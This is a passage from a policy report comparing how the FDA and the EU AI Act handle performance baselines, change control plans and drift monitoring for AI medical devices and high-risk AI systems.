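None of the main American and European texts on monitoring sets a standard reference period comparable to WMO's. Rao and colleagues list "establishing performance baselines and thresholds" among the gaps in current practice. Workshop participants wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. They also asked how often to monitor, and whether to do so on a schedule or in response to particular events. The NIST report lists these questions as unresolved and recommends neither a fixed nor a rolling baseline.

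In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also asked people who use AI medical devices what timeframe they consider when evaluating performance, what triggers a closer assessment and how they define degradation. The agency accepted that static benchmarks may help establish a baseline, but noted that they are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions.

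The rules for planned changes are more developed. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and sets performance requirements for them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, an update that follows an FDA-authorised plan generally does not need a new application as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives nonbinding advice on these plans. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) tells companies to specify and validate each change up front and then make it exactly as planned.

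A performance requirement is a level that an update must reach, not a period to compare it with. It still limits after-the-fact choices, because the manufacturer must commit to it before the update exists.

The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has been a draft since January 2025. The agency has made finishing it a priority for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

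In August 2026 the FDA came closer to a fixed reference with *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not set policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that current quality rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes a device's design, but a generative model's performance may drift without any distinct change. The discussion paper therefore suggests repeating benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of the device's work, and monitoring for declines in performance.

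Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) interprets the assessment before sale as the baseline, because a modified device would be "re-benchmarked against the same capabilities". Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, has long argued for less testing before sale and more monitoring afterwards. Its reading is plausible, but a benchmark from before sale does not include real users. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring. If that meant less thorough initial testing, the fixed reference would be less precise while regulators relied on it more.

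The paper leaves open who should act when the company behind the underlying model changes it without the device manufacturer's involvement. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test nightly would be enough to catch such a change. By early November 2026, the discussion paper had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

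The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the data must let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The article sets an absolute standard and no reference period, so a system could become steadily worse and still comply if it started well above the minimum.

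The original article, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the European Commission to adopt binding rules with a template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The amended article provides for guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The template could still call for providers to state a baseline, but until it appears, they have to choose their own.
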